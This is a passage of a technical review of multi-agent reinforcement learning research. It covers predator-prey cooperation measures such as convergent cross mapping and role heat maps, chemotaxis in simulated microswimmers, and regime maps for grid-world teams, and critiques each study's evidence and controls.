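Researchers sometimes treat a gap in reward as evidence of cooperation. *Investigation of independent reinforcement learning algorithms in multi-agent environments* reports that MADDPG predators earned slightly more reward than independent learners on this task, and attributes the difference to better cooperation. But the evidence was a reward curve, which would also rise if each predator got better at intercepting prey. Barton and colleagues wanted a measure of collaboration that did not depend on reward.

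### How convergent cross mapping works

Researchers studying simulated predators borrowed a method from ecology. *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (Sugihara, May and colleagues, 2012) introduced convergent cross mapping (CCM) to distinguish causation from correlation in records of systems whose parts are hard to separate. A researcher could use it to test whether one predator's recorded position, X, influences another's, Y.

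1. Take Y's position at one moment together with its positions at a few earlier moments, and treat them as the coordinates of a single point. With three positions, the point is (Y(t), Y(t−1), Y(t−2)).
2. Do the same for every moment in the record. The points trace out a shape called a shadow manifold. A mathematical result called Takens' theorem says that, in a suitable deterministic system, such a shape preserves information about the state of the whole system, including the parts nobody recorded.
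3. Choose a moment and find the points nearest to its own. These are the other times when Y had been moving in a similar way.
4. Look up where X was at those times and average the positions, giving more weight to the nearest points. The average is an estimate of X at the chosen moment.
5. Repeat this for every moment and calculate the correlation between the estimates and X's true positions.
6. Start again with longer and longer stretches of the record. If X influences Y, the correlation should rise and then level off, because a longer record contains closer matches. This rise is the "convergence" in the name.

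One way to test whether X influences Y is to estimate X from Y, because an effect carries traces of its cause. *The limitations of non-mechanistic methods for characterizing pathogen-pathogen interactions* contrasts this with Granger causality, an older test that infers influence when X's past improves predictions of Y. Granger causality works best when X contains information that Y lacks. In a deterministic system, Y's history already contains information about X, so adding X's past may improve the predictions very little.

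### Why one predator became a pendulum

Convergent cross mapping (CCM) can falsely detect influence between two variables that only share a cause. *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease* applied it to simulated strains of a disease and found that it often detected interactions that did not exist, especially when the strains rose and fell together. It also gave false positives when one strain closely followed the seasons. CCM can similarly suggest that one predator influences another when both are only responding to the same prey.

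As a partial remedy, Ye, Deyle and colleagues (2015), in *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping*, extended the method to use time lags to check whether the apparent cause comes before its effect. However, *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* shows that this check can fail.

Barton and colleagues instead replaced one predator's behaviour at test time with the motion of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), which suits CCM because it is erratic but deterministic. The modified predator no longer pursued the prey, so the prey could not be a shared cause of its movements and those of its partners. If the partners' paths still contained traces of the pendulum's motion, the modified predator must have influenced them.

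The Spring predators showed a clear influence, while the Chasers' score was indistinguishable from zero. The learned predators scored only slightly higher than the Chasers, a difference Barton and colleagues considered too weak to support a strong conclusion. The Spring predators had by far the strongest coupling but earned far less than the learned predators, so this kind of coupling did not explain a team's success.

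The test's weakness is that learned predators are unfamiliar with partners that ignore the prey, because their partners were learning to hunt throughout training. Suppose a predator had learned to go round the left of the prey whenever a partner closed in from the right. A partner swinging like a pendulum would seldom close in, so the predator would seldom have a reason to go left. CCM could then detect almost no influence in a team that cooperates on every real hunt.

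The Spring predators show only that the method can detect permanent coupling, because a spring pulls no matter what the partner is doing. To test whether the method can also detect cooperation that depends on the partner hunting, the researchers would have needed a second hand-written team that cooperates only during a hunt.

The Chasers' score also raises a question about CCM's sensitivity. A trained prey presumably dodges the pendulum predator too, and the Chasers follow the prey, so the pendulum predator should indirectly influence the Chasers, but CCM detected no influence. Either the prey hardly reacted to the pendulum predator or CCM missed a real but weak effect. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* lists false negatives among the known failures of such methods.

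Barton and colleagues write in their introduction that the algorithm "does not exhibit coordinated behavior between agents", which is more than the test can show. They are more careful in their discussion, where they say only that they did not find strong evidence of coordination. Their general point, that a high reward does not prove collaboration, does not depend on the pendulum test.

### Less disruptive interventions

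Giving a learned predator a different partner that still hunts can reduce the problem of unfamiliarity. In a student project with the Army laboratory, described in the poster *Identification of Emergent Collaborative Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Howell, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021) paired learned predators with two kinds of hand-written partner, Chasers and Interceptors. Interceptors aim for where the prey is going. The learned predators' typical distance from the prey varied with their partners, which Howell and colleagues interpret as adaptation to teammates.

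This is suggestive, but a prey will flee an Interceptor differently than it flees a Chaser, so even a predator that ignored its partners would end up at a different distance. Replaying one recorded prey path with different partners would rule out this explanation. The poster also cites 2019 work in which Derrik Asher and colleagues at the laboratory found significant coordination in teams of this kind.

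Another option is to vary single actions. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines influence as how much one agent's next state depends on another's action in a given situation, when every action has some chance of occurring. The measure is conditional mutual information, which is zero if the choice of action makes no difference. The partner could then keep hunting as usual except for the action under study.

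For some behaviours, researchers can remove the shared cause. *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors* (Li, Li and Zhao, 2023) trained simulated prey that came to move in flocks. Their alignment score rose from about 0.65 to 0.82 during training, compared with an average of about 0.64 for random headings. Prey fleeing the same predator would also head in the same direction, so the researchers tested the trained prey without predators, and they still aligned. Removing the prey would be less informative in a study of predators, because they would have nothing to hunt.

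Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018), in *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*, then proposed using CCM as a training signal. Agents would learn from their CCM score as well as from the task, up to a target level of coordination. The paper reports no results, but it predicts that agents with a very low target would pursue the task to their partner's detriment, while agents with a very high target would oscillate in response to each other and ignore the task. Training on the score would make it weaker evidence of teamwork, since agents could raise it with movements that don't help the hunt.

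### Fifteen hunting conditions

Tsutsui and colleagues modified the same family of simulations to study collaborative hunting, which biologists define as hunting in which predators take different and complementary roles. They varied the number of predators (one, two or three) and the predators' acceleration (120%, 100% or 80% of the prey's). They also varied whether every predator received the reward for a catch or only the one that made it. The reward rule makes no difference with a lone predator, so there were 15 conditions.

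Each agent learned independently with its own deep Q-network, so the predators had no central critic like the one in MADDPG. They trained for a million episodes and received +1 for a catch and −1 for leaving the area. A hunt lasted at most 30 simulated seconds.

When predators were faster than the prey or equally fast, even a lone one succeeded in 99% of hunts, which left almost nothing for teamwork to improve. A slow predator rarely succeeded alone, and success rose with each additional predator. Tsutsui and colleagues therefore limited the rest of their analysis to slow predators. (They plot the success rates for these hunts without printing the numbers.)

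### Better than independent hunters?

More predators should catch more prey even without teamwork. To allow for this, the study used a baseline from research on animal hunting. If a lone predator succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1−p, and n independent predators all fail with probability (1−p)ⁿ. At least one of them therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1−p)ⁿ

If p is 0.2, for example, two predators should succeed in 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of hunts and three in 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The trained groups did much better than their baseline in every condition except the one with two predators and no shared reward. Tsutsui and colleagues did not include the baseline in their statistical tests, so this comparison relies on the plotted averages.

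A group can beat this baseline without coordinating. The formula describes separate hunts, but these predators chase the same prey at the same time. A prey that turns away from one predator may run into another, even if the two predators ignore each other. A stricter null model would put two frozen copies of the lone predator in the arena with one prey. If predators trained in a group caught more than these copies, the difference would have to come from something they learned in that training.

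The success rate also depends on what counts as a successful hunt. In the published peer review, reviewers for the journal eLife asked what happened when the prey left the area. Tsutsui and colleagues replied that predators received no reward for this in training, but that the evaluation counted it as a successful hunt because a trained prey may leave while trying to evade several predators. That is a reasonable choice, but some of the groups' advantage may come from prey that left the area. Counting catches and exits separately would show how much.

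The study reports averages over "10 random seeds", but as in the Pong study, the seeds varied the test games, not the training. Each seed sets the starting positions for 100 test episodes, so each condition has 1,000. The error bars are barely visible, but they don't show how often training would produce similar agents. This matters because, according to Howell and colleagues, earlier work found that predator teams trained under identical conditions can behave differently.

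### Chasers and blockers

To look for roles, Tsutsui and colleagues divided the arena into 1,600 squares and made a heat map for each agent. They then correlated each predator's map with the prey's. A correlation near 1 means the predator spent its time in the same places as the prey, and a correlation near 0 means their maps were unrelated.

| Condition | Predator 1 | Predator 2 | Predator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
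| One predator | 0.95 | – | – |
| Two, individual reward | 0.83 | 0.78 | – |
| Two, shared reward | 0.65 | 0.01 | – |
| Three, individual reward | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Three, shared reward | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

With individual reward, two predators both covered much the same ground as the prey, and the study describes such predators as chasers. With shared reward, one predator did this while the other, described as a blocker, stayed mostly in a few places. In one example, two predators with shared reward caught the prey in three seconds because one took a different route. From the same starting position, two predators with individual reward both headed for the prey and failed to catch it in 30 seconds.

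The maps are good evidence that the predators behaved differently, but they can't show that the second predator was blocking anything. Because the reward is shared, an idle predator would still receive the reward when its partner made a catch, and its map would also be unrelated to the prey's. The pair's high success rate makes idleness less likely, but a better chaser could also produce that rate.

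A more direct test would be to replace the supposed blocker, in some hunts with a motionless disk in the place it usually occupies and in others with a predator that moves at random. If the success rate fell in both cases, the blocker's responses would matter. If hunts with the disk succeeded just as often, the blocker would be useful as an obstacle but would not need to respond to its partner.

The three-predator results also weaken the link between roles and success. Groups with shared reward had more varied maps, but groups with individual reward did about equally well. One reviewer considered this a significant problem because it is hard to call a hunt collaborative when only one predator benefits. Tsutsui and colleagues replied that this may be a more limited form of cooperation, as in moray eels and groupers, which hunt together without sharing the prey.

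They also suggested that the success rate was high because, in a confined area, predators sometimes blocked the prey's escape by using the boundary and other predators' chasing, even with individual reward. This is plausible, but it means that a third predator may help mostly by taking up space. A larger arena would test that, since accidental blocking should be rarer there.

### From network activity to a written rule

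Tsutsui and colleagues also examined the activity inside the networks. For every situation, the units in a network's last hidden layer produce a list of numbers. The researchers plotted these lists as points on a flat map using t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar lists close together. They coloured each point by how far the two predators were from the prey.

With shared reward, points of similar colour lay together, so situations with similar distances produced similar network activity. With individual reward, the colours were more mixed. In the original manuscript, Tsutsui and colleagues claimed that "distance-dependent internal representations" mediated the collaboration. One reviewer objected that "mediated" is a causal claim and that the study had shown only correlations. To support a causal claim, the researchers would have to change the representations and see whether the behaviour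 changed as predicted. They accepted the objection and replaced "mediated" with "related to".

Additional evidence came from predators that followed hand-written rules. Each predator first checks whether it or its partner is closer to the prey. If the partner is closer, it checks whether a distance is below 0.4, in an arena 2 units wide. Depending on the results, the first predator chases, takes a shortcut or approaches, while the second either chases or ambushes. To ambush, the second predator goes to a spot near the top or bottom centre of the arena and waits.

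These predators produced paths and heat maps similar to those of the learned pair, which shows that a short set of rules is enough to produce the visible division of roles. Another reviewer pointed out that this doesn't show the networks had learned the same rules, and the researchers agreed that it was support rather than complete proof. The match is also less surprising because they took the ambush positions from the learned predators' behaviour. In addition to the rules based on distance, others kept the predators inside the boundary and determined which way round they drove the prey.

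A third reviewer suggested training networks to imitate the rule-based predators, to test whether reinforcement learning was needed to produce such maps. The imitators predicted the correct action at best 60–70% of the time, but their t-SNE maps also separated by distance to some extent. Even a purely linear network produced this pattern. The learned networks received the positions of all the agents as input, so some sorting by distance may result from the input and be little evidence of collaboration. The contrast between shared and individual reward is therefore more informative than the coloured map of the successful pair by itself.

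### Would the two tests agree on the same team?

The rule-based ambusher shows how the two studies could reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong. While it waits near a fixed spot, its path contains little information about its partner's movement, so CCM would probably find little influence even though the pair has divided the work. Spring predators would score highly on CCM, although they all follow the same rule and none has a special role.

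Barton and colleagues tested whether predators continually adjust to a partner's movements, while Tsutsui and colleagues looked for a division of roles. A team can have either one without the other. For example, predators could settle into fixed roles during training and then hunt well together without responding to each other at all.

Tsutsui's condition with three predators and a shared reward is the closest match to Barton's team of three with a common reward, but the learning algorithms were different. The experiments also ended differently: Tsutsui's hunts stopped at a catch, while Barton's predators went on collecting contacts for 2,000 steps. To find out whether the tests really disagree, somebody would have to apply both to the same frozen team.

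### Ten human prey

Tsutsui and colleagues also tested whether their predators could hunt an unfamiliar prey. Ten men aged 22 to 25 controlled the prey with a joystick and tried to survive for 30 seconds. Each played 50 episodes in each of the five conditions with slow predators. The predators again succeeded more often when there were more of them, although the t-SNE maps suggested that they were in situations quite unlike those in training.

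Lone predators occasionally behaved oddly, such as by staying in one place, but groups rarely did. This is good evidence that the groups had not simply memorised the habits of the prey they trained with. However, the human players were caught more often than the trained prey, so the test was not harder in every respect.

The trial is less informative about teamwork because the predators kept their usual partners. Letting a person control one of the predators would also have been useful. If the person, acting as the chaser, approached from an unusual direction, a blocker that responds to its partner should adjust, while one with a fixed habit should go to its usual place.

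### How much thinking does role division need?

Researchers have often seen collaborative hunting by lions and chimpanzees as a sign of advanced cognition, including aspects of theory of mind (the ability to represent what others know or want). Reports of similar hunts in birds, reptiles and fish have made this interpretation less certain. Tsutsui and colleagues argue that their simulated predators collaborated by mapping situations to actions, without any explicit mechanism for modelling other minds.

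The reviewers replied that the absence of an explicit model does not rule out an implicit one in the network's weights. Q-values, for example, depend on how capable the other agents are. Tsutsui and colleagues conceded that this would be difficult to check and narrowed their claim. They had originally written that the predators did not need to model "competencies of other agents", but the final version refers only to aspects of theory of mind. The researchers are certain that the agents do not infer mental states.

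The rule-based predators are better evidence than the learned ones that role division in this arena does not require theory of mind. Anyone can read the rules and confirm that they contain nothing about a partner's knowledge or intentions, yet they produce a chaser and an ambusher. This does not show whether animals use theory of mind, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The eLife editors were suitably cautious in their evaluation of Tsutsui and colleagues' article, writing that cooperative hunting can emerge from simple rules "in a highly idealized open environment".

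### Measuring a pair against its parts

In a 2026 grid-world study, Atif, Atif and colleagues combined several measures of coordination and wrote down their predictions before applying the measures to trained predators. One prediction, based on Tsutsui's work, was that predators would coordinate more when they were slower than the prey.

Its test with random movers as partners can be written as a formula. Let C(A, B) be the number of captures per step by trained predators A and B, and let R be a predator that moves at random. The pair's extra gain is

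C(A, B) − C(A, R) − C(R, B) + C(R, R)

Suppose two random predators together make 0.02 captures per step, and pairing either trained predator with a random one raises the pair's rate to 0.05. Each trained predator then adds 0.03, so the two trained predators should make 0.08 together if they hunt independently. If they make 0.10, that is 0.02 more than independent hunting would produce.

This is a better null model than the formula for separate hunts, because there are always two predators in the arena with the same prey. It still assumes that independent contributions add up. Two predators that ignore each other could exceed that sum if the prey often gets trapped between them, so Atif and colleagues also measured how often predators were close together at a capture and how often they flanked the prey from opposite sides.

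The prediction about speed was wrong. On the smaller grid, predators caught prey together most often when the speeds were equal and least often when the prey were faster. The trained predators also flanked less than random predators in 21 of 24 combinations of learning method and physical limits, mostly because the trained predators approached from the same side.

This is evidence against a general rule that slow predators learn to cooperate, but it does not refute the chaser and blocker result. "Catching together" requires both predators to be within one step of the prey, which would exclude a blocker that turns the prey back from further away. Atif and colleagues also used a different task, with two prey on a small grid, and faster prey could move two cells at a time instead of one. Their ten seeds were separate training runs, unlike Tsutsui's, so the results don't depend on one unusual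 team.

With faster prey, the one clear gain came on the smaller grid with unlimited stamina, where capture time fell from 40.8 to 23.7 steps when the pair took the best joint action from a central table instead of choosing separately. The pair outperformed its individual members and flanked more, which fits the idea that slow predators gain most from working together. But its members caught prey together no more often than random predators did, so the pair did not meet the study's full definition of coordination. On the larger grid, joint action did not help.

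Atif and colleagues suggest that incentives may explain why predators so rarely flanked. Going round to the far side can help the pair, but the predator that waits while its partner rushes in is worse off, much as in the Wolfpack game. They did not measure these payoffs. If they are right, sharing the reward should make waiting more attractive, which fits Tsutsui's results, where the clearest blockers appeared in the shared-reward conditions. But shared reward was not enough in the grid world, where the centrally trained predators learned from the team's total reward and still coordinated no more than independent learners.

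## Microscopic swimmers and grid-world teams: how conditions change what is learned

Atif and Atif tested whether predators coordinate more when they are slower than their prey. Researchers can test claims like this, about how behaviour changes with conditions, by running a parameter sweep. They train the same kind of agent many times, change one or two conditions between runs, and map which behaviour results. A behaviour that appears where it would be useful is probably a strategy. One that appears or disappears when a setting of the learning algorithm changes is more likely to be a by-product of training. Both inferences can fail, as sweeps of microscopic swimmers and of teams on a grid show.

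### Finding a source amid thermal noise

In *Environmental effects on emergent strategy in micro-scale multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Tovey, Lohrmann and colleagues (2023) simulated particles so small that molecules of the surrounding fluid constantly knock them about (Brownian motion). The particles resemble real ones that researchers coat on one side and drive with lasers. Once a second, each particle could move forward, turn clockwise, turn anticlockwise or do nothing.

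In the first task, ten particles had to find the source of a chemical whose concentration falls off as 1/r with distance r from the source. Each particle observed only the change in concentration since its last action. It earned a reward proportional to any rise and nothing for a fall. All ten shared one policy network, but no particle's reward depended on the others, so the task did not require teamwork.

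The researchers trained particles at 0, 150, 273, 300 and 350 kelvin. Water is frozen at the two lowest temperatures, so temperature is best understood here as a way to set the amount of noise. The random pushes grow with the square root of temperature, so they are absent at 0 K and only 13% stronger at 350 K than at 273 K. The largest contrast is therefore between no noise and some noise.

At each temperature, the researchers did ten training runs of 10,000 episodes. They then recorded the particles' paths in long simulations and measured how quickly the particles approached the source and how close they stayed. They also fed artificial concentration changes into the trained networks to find the probability of each action.

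At 0 K the particles approached the source in a shrinking orbit, while at 350 K they took a more direct path and then moved back and forth around it. Particles trained with noise generally arrived sooner and stayed closer, and those trained at 150 K came closest. Tovey and colleagues concluded that noise had led to a more direct strategy, because random pushes would knock a particle out of an orbit.

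However, the networks had learned much the same rule at every temperature. Particles mostly moved forward when the concentration rose and were more likely to turn when it fell, which resembles the "run-and-tumble" swimming of bacteria. Once a particle had learned to turn one way, it never turned the other way. Without noise, such a particle might well end up circling, and noise would break up the circles. Differences in the physics could therefore make the paths differ even if the strategy was the same.

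To find out, researchers could run the policies trained at 0 K at 350 K, and vice versa. If the 0 K policies also took direct paths in the warmer fluid, the sweep would have changed the paths but not the strategy. The swap would also help show how temperature affects training, since Brownian motion perturbs every action and so encourages exploration, as Tovey and colleagues note. If policies trained at 350 K did better at 0 K than those trained at 0 K, the extra exploration would be the likely reason.

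The reward may also have encouraged the orbits. A particle that moves from r = 10 to r = 5 receives 1/5 − 1/10 = 0.1, before scaling. It loses nothing by moving back out and receives another 0.1 when it returns, whereas a particle that stays at the source receives nothing more. A path could exploit this only by looping in and out, not by spiralling steadily inwards. Measuring how much of the reward came from repeated approaches would show whether the orbits were partly a way to collect it.

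### Turning a rod

The second task, rotating a rod, did give the particles a reason to cooperate. Each particle had five "vision cones" that gave a blurred reading of how many other particles and how much of the rod lay in each direction. It earned a small reward for approaching the rod and a larger one when the rod turned faster. The researchers divided the larger reward according to each particle's share of the torque, or turning force.

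Heat alone also turns the rod a little. To allow for this, Tovey and colleagues subtracted the rod's speed in simulations without active particles, a sensible null model. The particles turned the rod faster with some noise than with none, but above 150 K the speed fluctuated and fell. At every temperature the particles gathered near the ends of the rod, most strongly at 150 K. At 273 and 300 K they moved somewhat towards the middle, perhaps to avoid sliding off, and at 350 K they were back at the ends.

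The researchers suggest that the last reversal may be an alternative strategy. But the noise is only 8% stronger at 350 K than at 300 K, and there were only ten runs at each temperature, so variation between runs is at least as likely to explain the reversal.

Pushing at the ends is also less surprising than it looks, because the reward depended on torque and a push there produces the most. Heuthe, Panizon and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence that it is a real solution in *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots*. They trained 30 to 35 real laser-driven particles, each 6 micrometres wide, to turn a rod 100 micrometres long. They rewarded each particle by comparing how far the rod had turned with how far it would have turned in a short simulation without that particle. This reward did not refer to torque or position, but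 the particles still learned to push the two ends in opposite directions. In simulations, a reward based on torque led to worse performance and biased strategies.

The particles earned the same reward whichever way the rod turned. A trained swarm always turned it in the same direction, but that direction varied between training runs. The choice of direction was therefore learned and regular but served no function, whereas pushing from opposite ends made the rod turn. A researcher with only one training run would have found the direction and the pushing equally regular.

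### Three rules that produce similar paths

Tovey, Lohrmann and Holm (2024), in *Emergence of Chemotactic Strategies with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the chemical task with particles of different shapes, sizes and speeds. (Chemotaxis is movement guided by a chemical.) They did 20 training runs for each size and speed, and compared the results with a physical limit on swimming called the Péclet number:

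Pe = a v / D

Here a is the particle's radius, v its swimming speed and D its diffusion coefficient, a measure of how quickly random motion displaces it. When Pe is well below 1, random motion overwhelms swimming. Small particles are at a severe disadvantage because the study set speeds in body lengths per second. A particle with half the radius therefore swims half as fast and diffuses twice as quickly, which makes its Péclet number one-eighth as large. A second Péclet number compares steering with random rotation.

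A run counted as successful if the particles stayed within 15 micrometres of the source for the second half of the test. Success generally began near the line where the Péclet number for swimming passes 1. The limit for steering was less strict, since fast particles often succeeded even when random rotation was stronger than their own turning. In a few runs, particles succeeded well below the theoretical limit. Tovey and colleagues concluded that the agents learn chemotaxis as soon as it is physically possible.

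The agreement is good evidence because the researchers calculated the line from the physics without using the training results. However, weak swimmers also get a less reliable reward signal, so learning could break down near the same line for a different reason. Testing a hand-written rule on particles below the line would separate the two explanations. If particles following the rule reached the source where trained particles did not, the training would be partly responsible for the limit.

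The comparison covers limits on movement but not on sensing, because the simulated particles measured changes in concentration exactly. Alonso and Kirkegaard (2023), in *Learning optimal integration of spatial and temporal information in noisy chemotaxis*, studied a cell with noisy sensing. A cell can compare concentrations across its body or over time, but comparing across the body works poorly for small cells when noise is high. They trained a network with memory that could combine both methods, and compared it with more constrained versions.

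The paths of Tovey's successful particles were too similar to sort by strategy. The researchers therefore probed the networks with a range of concentration changes, recorded the probability of each action and used a clustering algorithm to group the results:

| Strategy | Concentration rises | Concentration falls | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and Rotate | Move forward | Turn, always the same way | 83.5% |
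| Gradient Gliding | Move forward | Mostly move forward; sometimes turn if the change is tiny | 12.9% |
| Brownian Piloting | Move forward | Do nothing and let random motion do the turning | 3.6% |

The shares add up to 100% because the algorithm had to put every network into one of four clusters. The researchers also found rarer "exotic" policies by inspecting the networks directly.

Brownian Piloting appeared in small particles, for which random rotation is stronger than steering. The strategy would make sense under those conditions, which supports a functional explanation. But Tovey and colleagues also write that active turning would do no better than sitting still there. If both work equally well, the reward favours neither, and which one a network learns may depend on chance. Tovey and colleagues also describe an exotic policy that almost always does nothing as one that "preserves energy".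 The reward did not penalise swimming, so saving energy can't be why the particles learned it.

The evidence for Run and Rotate is stronger because similar behaviour has emerged in other systems. Liu, Pak and Tsang (2025), in *Learning to Navigate in Chemical Fields Without A Map*, found a run-and-tumble strategy in a simulated swimmer that moves by changing shape. Tovey and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a genetic algorithm and Q-learning also produced this strategy. The behaviour is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one training method. The agreement is weaker evidence about bacteria, because a swimmer that senses only whether conditions are improving can do little but carry on or turn.

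### Teams on a grid

In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Azusa Yamaguchi trained teams of agents to reach a single goal on a square grid. The 19 conditions used grids 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells wide and teams of 2 to 288 agents, which occupied about 3% to 50% of the cells. Each condition had 50 training runs. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.005 for each step.

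The agents learned by Q-learning, like the Pong agents, and Yamaguchi recorded the temporal-difference error (δ), which drives each update. To calculate it, the agent's earlier estimate of its return is subtracted from the estimate it makes one step later, after seeing the reward and the new state. Suppose an agent estimates the value of a step at 0.50, receives a reward of −0.005 for taking it and arrives in a cell where the best action has an estimated value of 0.60. With Yamaguchi's discount factor of 0.95, δ = −0.005 + 0.95 × 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.065. If the learning rate α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.5065. In a predictable environment the errors shrink as the estimates improve, but they can recur if the other agents keep changing their behaviour.

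Yamaguchi used double deep Q-learning, in which one network chooses the best next action and a slowly updated copy estimates its value. This reduces the overestimation that comes from taking the maximum of the estimated values. Although the title calls the agents independent, they shared one network and one store of past experience. Yamaguchi added an identity number to each agent's observations so that the agents could take on different roles.

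The success rate was the share of test episodes in which every agent reached the goal. The stability index was

S = 1 − v / v_max

where v is the variance of the temporal-difference error during training and v_max is the highest variance in any condition. Yamaguchi used S to track "kernel drift", meaning that the consequences of an agent's actions change as the other agents learn.

The resulting map has three regimes. On small grids with few agents, success and stability were high. In a "fragile" region, coordination was intermittent. On large or crowded grids, a regime Yamaguchi calls "jammed/disordered", the whole team almost never reached the goal.

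The best evidence for the fragile region comes from comparing two teams over time. A team of 16 on the 16-cell grid quickly learned to arrive at about the same time, while a team of 18 on the 24-cell grid repeatedly lost and regained this ability. The teams were almost the same size, so the number of agents can't explain the difference.

### How the regimes depend on the measures

The borders between the regimes are less well supported. Yamaguchi set a threshold for each measure at its 60th percentile, which would divide almost any set of results into high and low. The map shows each condition's distance from the point where the two thresholds meet. If success and stability decline together, this distance will usually fall and then rise, so a contour line will appear on each side of the dip. Yamaguchi calls these two lines a "double Instability Ridge" and compares the change to a phase transition,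 such as water freezing. With only four grid sizes, it is hard to distinguish an abrupt transition from a steep but smooth decline.

Success also becomes harder to achieve as teams grow, because every agent must reach the goal. If each agent independently had a 99% chance of doing so, the whole team would succeed in 98% of episodes with 2 agents, 83% with 18, 24% with 144 and 6% with 288. Some of the collapse at high density would therefore appear even if agents never got in each other's way. The share of agents that reach the goal would be a fairer measure.

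Episodes also ended when the accumulated reward reached 80% of the number of agents. If this rule applied in the tests, an episode with a large team could end before the last few agents arrived. Only teams that arrived almost together would then succeed, which could partly explain Yamaguchi's finding that coordination requires synchronised arrival.

The stability results are inconsistent. The main text describes S as low in the jammed regime, but the appendix reports that the variance of the errors was small there, which would make S high according to the formula. A small variance is also ambiguous, because agents that never find the goal receive the same penalty at every step, which is easy to predict.

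Grid size and density also changed the training. The share of random actions fell to its minimum of 1% after about 230 episodes on every grid, although a large grid takes longer to search. The shared store held 100,000 transitions. If each agent's step counts as one transition, the store could hold about 780 full-length episodes with the smallest team but fewer than two with the largest. Large teams may have failed partly because they explored too little or learned from a very short stretch of experience.

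### Removing the identity numbers

Yamaguchi repeated the training without identity numbers on the two smaller grids, with 25 runs per condition. Success no longer varied with density, the variance of the errors stayed low, and the three regimes disappeared. The updates to the network became larger and more erratic. Yamaguchi concluded that small differences between agents cause kernel drift, and that the regimes therefore arise from the agents' interaction rather than from the algorithm.

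The intervention shows that the regimes depend on the identity numbers, but there are several possible reasons. If nothing else in the observations identified which agent the network was controlling, the agents may have needed the numbers just to navigate. Encoding the numbers also takes one input per agent, which adds 2 inputs for the smallest team and 128 for the largest team on the 16-cell grid. Crowded teams in the original sweep therefore also had more inputs to learn from.

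Yamaguchi's theoretical argument also has a gap. Kernel drift is a change over time, but removing the identity numbers eliminates only lasting differences between agents. Identical agents still change together as they learn, so each agent's environment still changes. Giving the agents new numbers at the start of every episode would be a better control, since it would prevent fixed roles without shortening the input.

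### When the same settings lead to different results

A map usually shows one average for each condition, which can mislead if training runs end in different places. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of deep Q-learners on small repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that explored by taking occasional random actions settled at one of two fixed points, where further learning no longer moved them. An average of the two would describe an outcome that no run had reached. A difference in behaviour between the runs is less certain, because the researchers plotted values inside the learning system that do not correspond directly to action probabilities.

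*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) has a clearer example, because its plots show how likely two players are to cooperate. The number of stable outcomes depended on the discount factor and the amount of exploration. When there was more than one, the players' starting policies determined which one they reached.

Runs can also differ because some agents learn more slowly. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), ten runs of the same self-play training produced agents that beat a random opponent in 55.7% to 93.9% of games. The two weakest were still improving when the researchers measured them.

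The main studies used these numbers of training runs:

| Study | What varied | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tovey and colleagues, first study | Temperature | 10 |
| Tovey and colleagues, follow-up | Size, speed and shape | 20 per size and speed |
| Yamaguchi | Grid size and density | 50, or 25 without identity numbers |
| Rudd-Jones and colleagues | Game, exploration and discount factor | 8 |

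All of these are better than the three runs behind the hide-and-seek curves. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an analysis of Atari games in which comparisons based on five runs per task made a worthless change look helpful about half the time. Ten runs are probably enough to compare orbits at 0 K with direct paths at 350 K, but they are weak evidence for a new way of turning a rod at 350 K. Plotting every run separately would show readers whether a middling average came from ten runs near that average or from two distinct groups.

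### Varying the task and the learning settings together

A behaviour can depend on a learning setting without being an artefact, because some effective strategies are harder to learn than others. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), raising the learning rate α was enough to turn a highly cooperative population into one that always defected, but this doesn't show that cooperation was useless to the agents that learned it. In hide-and-seek, ramp defence is an effective strategy even though agents trained with small batches did not reach it in the time allowed.

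The discount factor is especially hard to classify because it is a setting of the algorithm but also determines how much weight an agent gives to later rewards. The same study found that cooperation increased with the discount factor, which may be a sensible response to weighting later rewards more heavily.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues report a case where that explanation doesn't work. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A player's choice does not affect the payoffs available in the next round, so the discount factor should not change which choice is best. Yet the agents' tendency to cycle between choices weakened as the discount factor approached 1, and the cycling stopped when the researchers reduced random exploration to zero by the end of training, so the learning process is the more likely explanation.

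A stronger design varies the task and the learning settings together. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) did this for agents with neighbourhoods of different sizes. A higher learning rate reduced cooperation in small neighbourhoods and increased it in large ones, and cooperation almost disappeared when the discount factor was 0.7 or lower. Although the amount of cooperation depended heavily on these settings, there was a best neighbourhood size for cooperation across the settings tested, so this finding is more likely to reflect the task than the learning settings. Researchers who study pricing agents can make a similar check by giving the agents a finer grid of prices.

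Yamaguchi's map would be worth testing the same way, by repeating the training with more exploration on large grids and a larger store of experience for large teams. If the fragile region stayed at the same sizes and densities, congestion would be a good explanation for it. If it moved or disappeared, the map would mostly show where the original training settings stopped working.

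## Harvesting and hunting games: measuring cooperation and conflict

All the agents in Yamaguchi's grid teams had the same goal, so one success rate could summarise a team's performance. A single score works less well when agents compete for a resource they can collectively use up. In a social dilemma, each agent can gain by doing something that leaves the group worse off. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, players choose to cooperate or defect. Agents in harvesting and hunting games choose among movements instead, so researchers must decide which patterns of movement count as cooperation.

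### Gathering and Wolfpack

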